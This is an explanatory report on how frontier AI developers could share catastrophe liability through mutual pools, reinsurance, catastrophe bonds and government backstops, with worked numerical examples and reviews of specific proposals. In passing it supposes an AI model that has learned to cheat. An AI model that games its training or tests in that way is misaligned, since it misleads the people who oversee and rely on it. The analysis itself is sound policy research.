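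| Terrorism, Britain | Most commercial property insurers | Treasury loans, so far unused | Good by the time Pool Re began | Continued through Pool Re |
| Doctors' mutuals | Often thousands of doctors in one state | Little at first | Partial: claims were rising, but courts could still surprise insurers | Continued under new owners |
| ACE and XL | 34 and 68 founding companies | None at first, then public shareholders | Good: the crisis had already begun | Continued and grew |
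| Cyber, 2017 and 2024 | Thousands of policyholders, through commercial insurers | Insurers' other business and reinsurers | Partial: insurers knew the danger, but many policies did not mention it | Grew, with new exclusions |

The number of members mattered less than how much each had to pay relative to its income. OIL managed with 83 members and ACE began with 34, but both limited how much they would pay for a disaster. A pool of six developers could also pay its claims if it set its limits low enough, but it would then leave most of a catastrophe uncovered, as OIL did with Katrina.

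Outside money returned fastest after the hurricanes. Between 2004 and 2008, commercial insurers' claims for Gulf storms were more than four times their premiums, but few left the region. Dismukes and Peters list 11 new reinsurance ventures that brought in about $2.1 billion in 2006. Investors also bought more catastrophe bonds, which pay high interest but lose their value if a specified disaster happens. Sales rose from $2 billion in 2005 to $7 billion in 2007.

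Investors could estimate how often hurricanes strike, and a storm in the Gulf would do little harm to most of their other investments. Terrorism was harder to model, and Pool Re bought no reinsurance from private companies until 2015, more than twenty years after its founding. AI catastrophes may be even harder to model, and many investors already own shares in developers, chipmakers and cloud companies, so they could lose money on those shares in the same week that a pool asked them to pay its claims.

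Insurers paid for most of the insured damage on 11 September because few of their policies excluded terrorism, and Merck eventually recovered money because its policies had not clearly excluded a cyberattack. Insurers then expected further attacks and rewrote their contracts to exclude them, so the warning helped them more than it helped victims. They are already adding exclusions for AI, before any catastrophe. Victims of the first AI catastrophe may therefore be in the position of a business bombed in early 2002, after insurers had excluded terrorism and before Congress had done anything to replace the lost cover.

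## Is a mutual worth having if it cannot diversify the risk?

A mutual can be worth having even if its members' worst losses would happen at the same time. As long as some members still have money, it can compensate victims whose developer cannot pay. It also gives each developer a reason to care how safely its rivals work. This incentive is the main argument of most people who propose an AI mutual, and it depends on whether the mutual could tell a safe developer from a careless one. But the mutual's safety rules could also make its members more alike, and so more likely to fail together.

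### How to share a loss that strikes everyone

Diversification makes a group's losses more predictable, while risk sharing only determines who pays for them. Economists have known since the 1960s how a group should share a loss it cannot diversify away. Borch (1962) studied insurance companies that trade risks with one another in *Equilibrium in a Reinsurance Market*. In the best arrangement, what each company ends up with depends only on the group's total loss, not on which company had the accident.

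Suppose a developer would be much poorer after its own catastrophe than after a rival's. It would give up some money in years when the rival fails in exchange for more in years when it fails itself, and the rival would want the opposite trade. Both gain from such trades until neither is poorer after its own catastrophe than after the other's.

Borch (1985), in *A Theory of Insurance Premiums*, gives a short version of the mathematics. Let y_r be the wealth that member r has left after all losses and payments. A utility function u_r describes how much the member values each level of wealth, and its slope u_r′ is the value of one more dollar. No trade can help one member without hurting another when

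k_r u_r′(y_r)

is the same for every member, where the constants k_r depend on how well each member bargained. If the group then loses one more dollar, member r bears this fraction of it:

T_r / (T_1 + T_2 + … + T_n)

T_r is the member's risk tolerance, −u_r′/u_r″, which is high for a company that hardly minds a gamble.

Suppose two large developers each have three times the risk tolerance of each of four small ones. If they share losses in proportion to risk tolerance, each large developer bears 30% of any loss and each small one bears 10%. After a $20 billion catastrophe at any one of the six, each large developer pays $6 billion and each small one pays $2 billion. If all six have such a catastrophe, each large developer pays $36 billion and each small one pays $12 billion. If every developer is equally likely to fail, the large ones pay more than their own expected losses, so each small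 one would owe them a fee. With a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe at each developer, each small one would have to pay about $80 million a year for the large ones to break even on average.

This result does not require losses to be independent, but members gain from sharing a common loss only if their risk tolerances differ. If all six had the same risk tolerance and failed at once, each would pay $20 billion, as it would without the arrangement.

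Some members may be unwilling to risk everything. Borch gives an example in which one party has wealth c and a utility function that makes losing all of it infinitely bad. Under the best arrangement, that party always pays less than c, however large the loss, and the other party pays the rest. A small developer might bargain for a similar limit, which would leave Google or Meta to pay for most of the damage from the worst catastrophes.

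Borch assumes that the companies agree on the odds and hide nothing from one another. This is reasonable for reinsurers, whose contracts require good faith, but AI developers keep many of their methods secret and might disagree about whose models are the most dangerous. They would also have to negotiate the terms, because Borch found that a market in which everyone accepts the going price does not generally reach the best arrangement.

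### What a mutual leaves with its members

Doherty and Dionne (1993), in *Insurance with Undiversifiable Risk*, extend Borch's work to explain why so many mutuals had recently appeared, including during the American liability crisis of the 1980s. They compare an ordinary policy, which transfers the whole risk to the insurer for a fixed price, with one that fully covers the risk particular to each policyholder but leaves policyholders with the risk common to the group. Under the second policy, their final cost rises in years when the whole group does badly. They show that when losses are correlated, the second policy is the better contract and leads to more trade in insurance.

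In the earlier example, six developers each face a 1% yearly chance of a $20 billion catastrophe, and half of that chance comes from a shock that would hit all six. An outside insurer that sold them full cover would need $120 billion available for the shock. If its investors wanted to earn 5 percentage points a year more than on a safe investment, that extra return would cost $6 billion a year, five times the developers' expected yearly losses.

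Under a split policy, the six developers pay $3.3 billion each if one fails and $20 billion each if all six fail. They are insured against being unluckier than the others, and they don't have to pay anyone to stand ready to cover the common shock. A mutual produces this split almost automatically, because its members receive smaller dividends or larger bills after a bad year. But in an earlier version of the paper, Doherty and Dionne point out that the contract matters more than the legal form, since an insurer with outside shareholders could sell the same policy. *Insurance Contracts and Securitization*, a later working paper, calls this division of risk the essence of mutual insurance.

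The insurers that American doctors and manufacturers founded fit the theory well. They also fit the simpler explanation that commercial insurers had stopped selling coverage and the buyers had no alternative. Doherty and Dionne say only that events in the crisis were compatible with their predictions.

A mutual has another advantage when nobody knows the odds of a loss. An insurer that charges in advance has to estimate the average loss to set a price, but members who pay afterwards can divide the actual bill. Doherty and Kleindorfer (2003), in *Ambiguity and the Insurance of Catastrophic Losses*, argue that uncertainty about the odds can itself be a reason to share risk. In their model, a company that distrusts its own estimates gives extra weight to the worst possible outcome.

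Suppose each of six developers assesses its risk by giving 10% of the weight to its worst outcome and 90% to its expected loss of $200 million a year. A developer on its own could lose $20 billion at worst, so it treats the risk as if it cost $2.18 billion a year. If the six form a mutual and at most one of them could ever have a catastrophe, no member could owe more than $3.3 billion, and each would treat the risk as if it cost about $510 million a year.

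This large gain depends on the model's assumption that a catastrophe strikes exactly one member, which may not hold for AI. If the developers believe that all six could fail together, however rarely, the worst outcome is a $20 billion loss whether or not a developer joins the mutual, and joining no longer makes the uncertainty easier to bear.

### If some members cannot pay

These theories mostly assume that members will pay what they owe, but default could be the main problem for frontier developers. Doherty and Kleindorfer mention in a footnote that a member might default on a premium due after the loss, and suggest capital requirements or deposits as a remedy.

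The energy companies in OIL bore their own uncovered losses, whereas bankrupt AI developers would leave theirs to the victims. A contract can therefore be ideal for the members but poor for the people they harm.

Suppose two large developers can each pay $100 billion and four small ones can each pay $10 billion. A catastrophe at any of them costs $20 billion. The table shows what victims receive with no sharing, with a mutual that charges every member an equal share, and with a rule that members with money left must also cover what the others cannot pay. In the last row, the disaster has reduced what each large developer can pay to $20 billion and what each small one can pay to $2 billion.

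| | Total damage | No sharing | Equal shares | Solvent members cover the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One small developer fails | $20 billion | $10 billion | $20 billion | $20 billion |
| All six fail | $120 billion | $80 billion | $80 billion | $120 billion |
| All six fail and the industry loses most of its value | $120 billion | $48 billion | $48 billion | $48 billion |

A mutual with equal shares doubles what victims receive when one small developer fails but adds nothing when all six fail. Making the solvent members responsible for the others' obligations helps even in a joint failure, because the large developers have money left after meeting their own. Once that money runs out, changing how the members split the costs cannot increase what victims receive.

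*Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* (Friedman, 2025) proposes shared residual liability, the closest proposal to the last column. If a frontier developer caused more damage than it could pay for, the law would make all the other frontier developers cover the excess. The idea is borrowed from the state associations through which American insurers pay the claims of failed insurers.

Under Friedman's rule, a developer that causes a catastrophe would still pay first, until its money ran out. This gives it more reason to be careful than an equal split does. If one developer in a six-member mutual cuts its yearly chance of causing a $20 billion catastrophe from 1% to 0.5%, it saves the group $100 million a year on average. With equal shares, it would keep only $17 million of that saving. Under Friedman's rule, it would keep $50 million if it had $10 billion to lose.

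Each developer would have a reason to watch the others, since it would share liability for whatever they could not pay. Friedman expects developers to share tools for making models safe and perhaps to form a mutual, as many large American law firms have done even though they compete for clients. Each developer's share of the unpaid amount would depend on its risk, estimated from figures such as computing power and AI revenue. These are easy to measure, but a careful developer and a reckless one of the same size would owe the same.

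Friedman does not discuss what happens if several developers fail at once. The proposal would work well if a small developer caused a catastrophe, which is also the case in which victims would otherwise be worst off. In a joint failure, it would rely on a few rich companies paying for their rivals' victims as well as their own. Those companies would be unlikely to volunteer, which is presumably why Friedman wants the law to require it.

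### A pool modelled on shipowners' clubs

In 1855, a year after a British law increased their liability, shipowners founded the first of the clubs that now insure them. *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners* (Afroze, 2026), an AAAI symposium paper, proposes similar pools for AI agents.

Twelve mutual insurance clubs now cover more than 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage. Each club pays ordinary claims itself, and they share any claim above about $10 million. They jointly buy reinsurance up to $3.1 billion, and their members have promised to cover one another beyond that, up to a total of about $9 billion. The clubs also inspect ships, and can charge careless owners more or refuse to insure them.

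Afroze would create separate pools for finance, healthcare and employment. Each would include the companies that sell AI systems and the larger organisations that use them, such as those that make more than 10,000 hiring decisions a year with AI. Victims could claim directly from the pool without proving fault, and the pool would then recover money from members that had broken its rules. A pool would pay the first $50 million of a claim, all the pools would share the next $450 million, and reinsurers would cover the rest.

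If a medical AI system causes $400 million of harm, the healthcare pool pays $50 million plus a third of the remaining $350 million, or $167 million in total, and the other two pools pay $117 million each. But hospitals, banks and employers may all use products built on the same model. If a flaw in that model costs each pool $400 million, each one still pays $400 million, so sharing does not reduce what any pool pays.

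Afroze doesn't discuss correlated losses. The paper lists three conditions for insurance that AI agents violate: losses happen by chance, insurers have a long record of them, and no policyholder can greatly change its own risk. Independence between losses is not one of them. The shipping clubs' 170-year history is good evidence that competitors can share enormous liabilities and enforce safety rules on one another. It is weaker evidence about shared flaws, because one ship running aground does not make another sink elsewhere.

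### A mutual whose main job is prevention

In a 2025 article, Trout avoids much of the difficulty by setting aside the usual reason for insurance, spreading risk, and asking when insurance makes accidents less likely. Insurance can easily make them more likely, since insured people have less reason to be careful, a problem economists call moral hazard. It reduces harm only if the insurer's inspections, conditions and research outweigh this effect.

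Trout finds that mutuals have the best record. They account for nearly all the prominent cases of insurers acting like regulators. Their members know the industry, put pressure on one another, and keep the savings when accidents fall. The effect of insurance on safety also depends on the type of risk. In studies of pollution insurance, cover for small, frequent spills sometimes led companies to pollute more, while cover for catastrophes such as major oil spills seems to have made them safer.

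Trout notes that insurers like to have many independent policyholders of a similar kind, but does not examine whether frontier developers would fail independently. Trout argues that having only a few policyholders is an advantage, because an insurer with thousands of small customers cannot afford to study each one. People in the industry told Trout that policies above roughly $100 million get much closer attention.

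The amount of cover that Trout suggests also makes correlation less dangerous. The law would require each leading developer to carry at least about $2 billion for specified catastrophes. If all six failed at once, the mutual would owe $12 billion, or $2 billion per member, a tenth of the $20 billion bill that worried Trout in 2025. The mutual could probably survive a common failure, but only because it would leave most of the damage to the developers and their victims, including 90% of a $20 billion catastrophe.

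Even $2 billion would be hard to buy elsewhere. Trout expects commercial insurers to charge 6% to 10% of the limit each year for a policy of a few hundred million dollars, and to refuse to cover much more than $500 million. At those rates, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year. Trout wants the government to encourage developers to form a mutual, and to threaten that it will otherwise force a pool of ordinary insurers to cover them at higher prices.

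Trout, Kvist and Dattani (September 2026) again argue for a mutual in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*. They complain that most lawsuits end in settlements drafted by lawyers, when experts should be investigating what went wrong. Their mutual would enforce safety standards, have members review one another's incidents, and pay for joint safety research. None of this requires the members to fail at different times.

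Trout, Dattani and Kvist all work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which Kvist and Dattani co-founded. Their *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* explains that the company develops standards, audits and risk models for insurers. It could therefore profit if developers had to buy insurance. The company did not fund Trout's 2025 article, and much of the historical evidence there comes from other scholars. But readers should be more cautious about the three writers' confidence that insurers can measure AI risk, since their company sells ways to measure it.

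Correlation most clearly strengthens the case for a mutual when it comes to joint research. In a post for LawAI, a research institute, Trout explained that fireproofing a house also protects its neighbours. The owner gains nothing from that added protection, but an insurer that covers the whole street does. Suppose a $60 million research project would reduce each of six developers' expected losses by $20 million. No developer would pay for it alone, but a mutual covering all six would save $120 million in expected losses. One project could not help them all if their flaws were unrelated, so a repair is worth more when the developers have more in common.

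### Can an insurer tell which developer is safe?

The main sceptics are Schwarcz and Wolff, who studied how insurers handled cybersecurity. According to Trout's summary of their 2025 paper, *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, they doubt that insurers could tell how risky one frontier developer is compared with another, because the technology is new and changes quickly. Premiums would so depend mainly on things that are easy to check, such as a company's size and the industries that use its products, and insurers would probably exclude the worst risks.

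A serious objection to a mutual that cannot diversify is that its premiums might not reward safety. If a developer doubles its spending on safety and its premium stays the same, the premium gives it no reason to spend more. The developer would also know that the other members would pay part of any loss it caused by neglecting safety.

Trout accepts much of this but replies that a government agency would struggle with the same problem, because most of the experts work for the developers. A mutual could borrow engineers from its members. It could also require a particular protection as a condition of cover, much as cyber insurers require a second login check, without calculating exactly how much the protection reduces the risk. Even a crude premium based on how widely a developer deploys its models would give it a reason to deploy them less widely, which matters if competition is pushing developers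 to release products too fast.

The nuclear industry provides Trout's best evidence that insurers can price a rare catastrophe. A 1981 study inferred from insurers' premiums that they expected a serious accident about once in 400 years of running a reactor, while the latest official estimate was once in 20,000 years. A 1992 review of actual accidents found that the insurers had been closer. They may have had an unfair advantage, since the official estimate dated from 1975, before the 1979 meltdown at Three Mile Island. But nuclear insurers also inspect each plant and charge more for those that do badly, and their ratings agree fairly well with the regulator's reports.

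Trout's evidence from cyber insurance is weaker. In 2017, the year of the NotPetya attack, American cyber insurers paid only about 32 cents in claims for every dollar of premiums, but most of the insured damage from the attack fell under other kinds of policy. Trout also concedes that good pricing across a whole market is little evidence that insurers can price individual customers well.

On balance, Schwarcz and Wolff seem right about premiums, at least for the first several years. A reactor changes little between inspections, while a developer may replace its best model within months. Their objection is weaker against required precautions and joint research, because the mutual only has to judge whether these are worth doing. A mutual could therefore prevent some accidents even if it charged all members of the same size the same premium.

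If courts hold a developer liable only when it has been less careful than the rest of the industry, a mutual that insures the whole industry might keep everyone's standards low to save money. Trout acknowledges this danger and treats it as another reason for strict liability. Borrowing members' engineers to inspect other members would also be difficult, because a developer might not want a rival's employee to examine its most valuable systems.

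### When a common standard makes a joint failure more likely

Suppose the mutual does raise standards, and requires all six developers to adopt the same precautions. The earlier example of a shared safety technique assumed that all of the developers' remaining risk would become common to the six, but a real standard would probably leave some of it separate. The chance that a shared cause strikes all six is the beta factor multiplied by each developer's yearly risk:

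βp

A standard that halves p therefore makes a joint failure more likely only if it more than doubles β.

In the first row of the table, each developer has a 1% yearly chance of a catastrophe, and a tenth of that comes from causes that strike everyone. The other rows assume that a standard has halved each developer's risk, but they differ in how the standard affects the beta factor.

| | Risk per developer | Beta factor | Chance that any fail | Chance that two or more fail | Chance that all six fail |
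|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No common standard | 1% | 0.1 | 5.4% | 0.22% | 0.10% |
| Standard, beta factor unchanged | 0.5% | 0.1 | 2.7% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Standard, beta factor doubled | 0.5% | 0.2 | 2.5% | 0.12% | 0.10% |
| Standard, beta factor quadrupled | 0.5% | 0.4 | 2.0% | 0.21% | 0.20% |

The chance that all six fail rises once the beta factor passes 0.2. The chance that at least two fail rises only once the beta factor passes about 0.41, because the standard also prevents many unrelated accidents from coinciding. If the beta factor is already 0.5 or more, it cannot double, so halving every developer's risk cannot make a joint failure more likely. A common standard is therefore most dangerous for developers that are quite different to begin with.

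In the last row, a catastrophe at all six developers happens about once every 500 years, compared with once every 1,000 years before the standard. If the catastrophe at each developer costs $20 billion and the mutual can pay at most $40 billion a year, the expected harm that it cannot pay for doubles from about $80 million to $160 million a year. But the total expected harm halves, to $600 million a year. Most potential victims would be better off with the standard, even though the mutual would be more likely to run out of money.

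That could change if a joint failure did far more damage than six separate ones. The standard in the last row would do more harm than good if a failure of all six cost over $720 billion, six times the total cost of six separate catastrophes. That is conceivable because customers of a failed model can usually switch to a rival's, but in a joint failure no rival's model would be working.

How much a standard raises the beta factor depends on what it requires. If every developer must use the same filter to block dangerous requests, an attacker who beats the filter can attack them all. Their defences will differ more if they must block the requests but can choose how, although they may all end up designing for the same test. A rule that limits what AI agents can reach, or requires developers to be able to withdraw a model quickly, could even lower the beta factor by keeping a failure from spreading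 as far.

Philadelphia had a similar experience with fire. Its wooden houses stood close together when Benjamin Franklin founded America's first fire mutual there in 1752, so the members' losses must have been highly correlated. According to Trout and colleagues, the mutual encouraged owners to build in brick. A brick house is less likely to burn or to set fire to the house next door, so encouraging everyone to use brick could reduce both the number of fires and the chance of losing a whole street.

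### Learning from one another's accidents

A mutual could also look for shared flaws directly, by having members report near misses so that the others can check for the same weakness. This reduces the risk of a joint failure more than the risk of separate ones, because the other members gain little from a report about a flaw that only one developer has.

Suppose the developers have adopted the standard that quadrupled the beta factor, so all six fail together in 0.2% of years. If incident reports led them to fix 60% of the shared flaws in time, the figure would fall to 0.08%, which is lower than before the standard. They would need to fix more than half of those flaws in time to make a joint failure less likely than it was before they had either the standard or the reports.

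Nobody knows whether frontier AI developers could insure one another, because some shared flaws might cause a catastrophe without causing a smaller incident first. A model that has learned to cheat will probably be caught doing something minor first, but a hostile government that finds a weakness could wait to exploit it in a single attack.

Developers could share incident reports without insuring one another. CSIS has proposed an AI incident database modelled on the system that airlines and pilots use. Unlike a voluntary database, a mutual could make reporting a condition of cover, and its members would have their own money at stake if a rival failed to fix a known flaw. But insurance also gives developers a new reason to hide near misses, because reporting one might raise their premiums. The mutual would have to charge members more for incidents they hid than for those they reported.

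## How could a pool be built to survive a common failure?

A mutual will not prevent every common failure, so it also needs a way to survive one. It can promise to pay for only part of the damage, which leaves victims to bear the rest. It can collect money from members in advance, during quieter years, or arrange for investors or taxpayers to pay. Each measure moves some of the loss away from the pool without reducing the damage. If a shock struck all six developers in the earlier example, only taxpayers could realistically cover most of the cost.

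### A limit of $20 billion per event

Each of the six developers has a 1% yearly chance of causing a $20 billion catastrophe, and half of that chance comes from a shock that strikes all six. Suppose their pool has an event limit, as OIL does, and that the limit is $20 billion.

| | One developer fails | A shock strikes all six |
|---|---|---|
| Total damage | $20 billion | $120 billion |
| The pool pays | $20 billion | $20 billion |
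| Each member's share of that payment | $3.3 billion | $3.3 billion |
| Left for others to bear | Nothing | $100 billion |

On paper, the limit makes the pool almost as safe as if its members failed independently. The pool's 1-in-250-year loss falls from $120 billion to $20 billion, and its expected payments fall from $1.2 billion to $700 million a year. The other $500 million a year of expected damage still happens, but the pool no longer covers it.

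Each developer still owes its own victims whatever the pool leaves unpaid. After the shock, that is $16.7 billion each, or $100 billion in total. Suppose again that two large developers can each pay $100 billion and four small ones can each pay $10 billion. The large developers together pay $33 billion of the total, the small ones together pay $27 billion before they run out of money, and victims bear the other $40 billion.

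Victims therefore receive $80 billion in total, the same as without a pool. The pool is useful in the 2.9% of years when one developer fails alone, and the limit lets members promise to pay in those years without also promising to cover every loss.

A yearly limit of $20 billion would avoid arguments about what counts as one event. It would reduce expected cover by only about $7.5 million a year, because in this example two or more developers fail separately in the same year about once in 2,700 years. But the pool could not safely pay the victims of a January catastrophe in full until the year ended, because victims of a second catastrophe might have a claim on the same money.

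A pool could go further and exclude multi-firm events, paying nothing if one cause leads to losses at several members. This would save the members another $100 million a year on average, but a small second loss could cancel a large claim. Suppose one developer's model causes $20 billion of damage, and investigators then find that the same flaw caused $1 million of damage at a rival. The pool would still pay $20 billion under an event limit but nothing under the exclusion, so each of the other members could save $3.3 billion by finding a related loss.

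CSIS criticises W. R. Berkley's exclusion for applying to any "actual or alleged use" of AI, so a business could lose its cover because a lawyer mentioned AI in a complaint. A pool that excluded every alleged common cause might never pay, because frontier developers have so much in common. To prove that two failures had the same cause, a pool would also need detailed records of what each model did.

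Trout and colleagues describe exclusions and low limits as blunt but effective tools for a young market. In a mutual, excluding common failures also removes the financial reason to look for shared flaws, because the mutual saves nothing by preventing losses it never pays for.

### Reserves and reinsurance

Members could build up a reserve before anything goes wrong. If each paid in its expected loss of $200 million a year, the fund would take almost 17 years to reach $20 billion, ignoring interest. The chance of at least one catastrophe in that time is about 45%. They could instead pay in $3.3 billion each at the start. But if they could have earned 5 percentage points more by investing the money in their own businesses, the reserve would cost them $1 billion a year together, which is more than the pool's expected annual payouts.

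In return, the reserve would still be there if the industry lost most of its value. In the earlier example, a common failure left each developer with a fifth of what it could otherwise pay, and victims received $48 billion of the $120 billion they were owed. A $20 billion reserve in government bonds would have raised that to about $59 billion. The gain is less than $20 billion mainly because the large developers would have paid part of that money anyway. A reserve invested in technology shares would be much less useful, since those shares would probably fall at the same time.

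Reinsurance can be far cheaper than a reserve because the same money can back many unrelated risks. Suppose a reinsurer covers the shock to developers and nine other disasters, such as an earthquake in Japan and a hurricane in Florida. Each has a 0.5% yearly chance of costing the reinsurer $20 billion. If the ten risks are independent, two or more disasters would happen in the same year only about once in 900 years, so the reinsurer could hold $20 billion for all ten. The developers' share of the cost of holding that money would be about $100 million a year, a tenth of what their own reserve would cost. They would also pay their expected loss of $100 million a year.

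The saving disappears if the reinsurer's other losses come at the same time. A flaw that affected all six developers would also harm their customers. As of March 2026, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was still silent, according to Trout and colleagues. Reinsurers back many of the policies involved and also own shares that might lose value in an AI disaster. A careful reinsurer would therefore offer the pool much less than $20 billion, or charge much more.

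Trout and colleagues expect that a catastrophe costing in the low tens of billions of dollars would strain private insurers but not exceed what they could pay. On that estimate, private insurers could cover one developer's $20 billion catastrophe but not the $100 billion that the event limit leaves after the shock.

### Catastrophe bonds and their missing trigger

Investors have far more money than reinsurers, and catastrophe bonds are a way to draw on it. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) explains how a developer could use one. A separate company sells the bond and keeps the investors' money in safe assets, while the developer pays them interest. If a specified disaster happens, the investors' money goes towards the damage.

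The article estimates that a bond would cost five to seven times its expected loss each year, because investors demand a high return for a risk they don't understand well. A bond with a 2% expected loss would therefore cost 10% to 14% of its value each year. If five developers each spent $10 million a year, they could support bonds worth $350 million to $500 million. The article suggests that the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years, but that would still be at most 4% of the damage from a shock to all six developers.

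By the same formula, a $20 billion bond that pays only after the shock, with an expected loss of 0.5%, would cost 2.5% to 3.5%, or $500 million to $700 million a year. The reinsurance in the earlier example would cost about $200 million. Bonds are expensive partly because each needs enough money set aside to pay in full, and that money cannot also back hurricane cover. Trout and colleagues note that bonds provide only about 0.5% of cover in the cyber market.

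A disaster would probably also hurt investors' AI shares, so AI Frontiers suggests they could protect themselves by betting against technology shares. That would help the investors, but whoever took the other side of the bet would lose money in the same disaster.

The greatest obstacle is the trigger, the condition that decides when a bond pays. A hurricane bond can use wind speed or air pressure, which weather agencies measure and which are a good guide to the damage. Leung and colleagues say AI catastrophe bonds have not appeared because there is no accepted equivalent for AI. They consider several possible triggers, including a service outage, a developer's decision to withdraw an update or suspend a model, and a total amount of claims.

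A bond with a poor trigger might not pay when there is a loss, or might pay when there isn't one. Investors call this basis risk. For example, a bond that paid after an eight-hour outage might pay for a harmless interruption. If the eight hours instead measured how long a bad update stayed available, the bond would not have paid for the CrowdStrike failure, because CrowdStrike withdrew its update after 78 minutes. A developer could also affect the trigger by choosing when to withdraw a model, whereas an insurance company cannot control when a hurricane arrives.

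Damages awarded in court would match the loss more closely but could take years. AI Frontiers also discusses a trigger based on the whole industry's losses, but raises the concern that it would give each developer less reason to be careful. Such a trigger may still be the best choice for the six-firm pool. A bond that paid when total losses exceeded $40 billion would leave a single failure to the pool and pay after the shock. Members would still owe their own share of the damage, which preserves some of their reason to be careful. But somebody would have to add up the losses while the lawsuits continued. One compromise in the article is to set the money aside as soon as a measurable event happens and release it once a court confirms liability.

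### What a government backstop costs

A government can borrow after a disaster, so it doesn't need to keep $100 billion ready. If private investors had to hold that amount and wanted an extra 5 percentage points of return a year, they would charge $5 billion a year to cover an expected loss of $500 million. A government backstop is therefore the cheapest way to cover the largest losses, but taxpayers would bear those losses, quite possibly in a recession that the same disaster caused.

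That recession could cost much more than the original damage. Trout and colleagues estimate that an AI disaster with about $100 billion of direct damage could, in the worst case, reduce American output by several trillion dollars over five years. One reason is that insurers might suddenly stop covering AI, as they stopped covering terrorism in 2001. Promising public money in advance could make them less likely to withdraw.

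The government could lend the $100 billion instead of giving it away. The six developers would together repay $5 billion a year for 20 years, or about $830 million each per year, plus interest. If the developers survived, the industry would bear the loss. If they didn't, the government could recover some of the money by charging everyone who buys AI services, including customers of companies that had done nothing wrong.

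Like other insurance, a government backstop creates moral hazard, and one that pays only for very large events can reward developers for failing together. Suppose the government pays everything above the pool's $20 billion event limit and charges nothing for this cover. If the developers fail independently, each expects to pay $200 million a year through the pool. If they always fail together, the pool pays $20 billion in 1% of years, and each developer expects to pay only $33 million a year. The expected damage is the same in both cases, but each developer expects to pay $167 million a year less when they fail together. Banks can have a similar reason to make the same bets, since a government may let one bank fail but is very unlikely to let them all fail.

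Charging each developer $167 million a year for the backstop would remove this advantage, but only if the fee fell for a developer that became less like its rivals. If everyone paid the same fee, becoming different would still cost a developer money.

Moral hazard would also remain if the government refused to create a backstop. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout argues that no government can credibly promise to let a critical industry collapse or leave disaster victims without help. Developers can therefore already expect some public support without paying for it. A formal scheme would at least let the government charge for its promise and require better security. Trout and colleagues add that the government could give insurers summary scores, which no private tester could provide, from classified tests of whether models help people build biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

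### Three plans for public money

Gregory Allen, who wrote the CSIS paper, wants Congress to design a backstop now but hold it back until there is enough data on AI incidents to set its terms. Developers and insurers would pay first, the industry as a whole would pay next, and the government would cover only what was left. The law would specify in advance what kind of model failure qualifies, how large the losses must be, and which official decides. If these points are left undefined, Allen expects lawyers to spend the program's first decade arguing about them, as Merck and its insurers did after NotPetya.

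A definition based on model failure could leave out some disasters that involve several developers at once, such as an attack in which criminals steal their models and use them as designed. A definition based on the size of the loss would be safer. Allen also says that a backstop would cost nothing if no catastrophe triggered it. That is true of payments to victims, but if developers got the backstop for free, they could become less careful as soon as Congress promised it.

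Allen says Trout and colleagues sketched a scheme in which companies bear about $500 million themselves and an industry pool covers the low tens of billions. In their own writing, $500 million is the layer of coverage that nuclear insurers provide, and the low tens of billions is the size of catastrophe that would strain private insurance. Neither figure is a worked-out estimate of what AI developers could afford.

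*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes a different role for a pool. Frontier developers would have to buy private liability insurance, an industry pool would absorb recurring losses short of a catastrophe, and the federal government would reinsure rare disasters. The plan draws on the example of federal support for crop, flood, medical malpractice and nuclear power insurance.

This division suits pooling better than the nuclear model does. Routine losses are frequent enough for members to average them out, while the government covers the losses that could strike all members at once. But companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars need little help with routine losses, and commercial insurers already cover some of them. The plan would also leave taxpayers to cover a catastrophe at a single developer, which is the loss that a pool of six could most usefully share.

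Trout's 2024 plan would require every developer that trained a model above a certain size to buy protection from the government rather than from private insurers. The fee for each training run would depend on the model's estimated risk. American nuclear operators once paid the government for similar protection, but their fees depended only on a reactor's maximum power, so an operator could not lower them by running the reactor more safely.

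To estimate the risk, the government would survey experts, including the developers' own. Each would answer a question, such as how likely a model of a given size is to cause a certain disaster, and predict how other experts would answer. Experts would earn a larger reward for giving an answer that is more common than respondents predicted. For example, if 30% of experts said the chance was above 1%, but respondents had predicted that only 15% would, those who gave that answer would receive a bonus. An expert who expects most others to be honest would earn the most on average by being honest too.

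Developers would still have a reason to understate their own risk, because it determines their fee. Trout suggests ignoring a developer's answers when the government calculates that developer's fee, and fining developers that coordinate their answers. The plan does not address common failures, but the survey could include a question about how likely several developers are to fail together, and the government could use the answers to set part of the fee.

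The government would use some of the fees to match developers' contributions to safety research. Under the matching formula, a project to which n developers contribute amounts c_1 to c_n receives

(√c_1 + √c_2 + … + √c_n)²

If six developers give $1 million each, the project receives $36 million, of which $30 million is public money. If one developer gives $6 million, the project receives only that $6 million. The formula therefore favours research that many developers want, which would include research into flaws they share.

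Congress could also expand its terrorism insurance program. The Treasury asked in 2026 how the program should handle cyber losses. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, replied that one weakness discovered by AI could affect thousands of organisations at once, and that insurers were unlikely to solve this problem alone or quickly enough.

### Combining the layers

Trout and colleagues sketch how these devices could be combined to cover frontier AI catastrophes. Developers would insure one another through a mutual, with help from ordinary insurers and reinsurers. Catastrophe bonds would add some money from investors, and the government would cover losses too large for any of them. Special liability rules would make it clearer who owes what. Trout and colleagues leave a full design to later work, and the proportions in their diagram are only illustrative.

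The next table uses invented amounts to apply the idea to the six-firm example. Each developer pays the first $2 billion of its own damage, and the pool then pays up to $18 billion per event, with each of three sources providing a third. The bond pays only if the industry's total losses exceed $40 billion.

| Who pays | One developer fails | A shock strikes all six |
|---|---|---|
| Developers, for their own damage | $2 billion | $12 billion |
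| The pool's reserve | $6 billion | $6 billion |
| Members' retrospective premiums | $6 billion | $6 billion |
| Reinsurers | $6 billion | $6 billion |
| Bond investors | Nothing | $5 billion |
| The government | Nothing | $85 billion |
| Total | $20 billion | $120 billion |

When one developer fails, it pays $4 billion in all, including its share of the reserve and the retrospective premiums, and each of the others pays $2 billion. After the shock, each developer pays $4 billion, and taxpayers cover $85 billion, or 71% of the damage. Without the government layer, developers would owe that $85 billion, and victims would bear whatever the developers could not pay.

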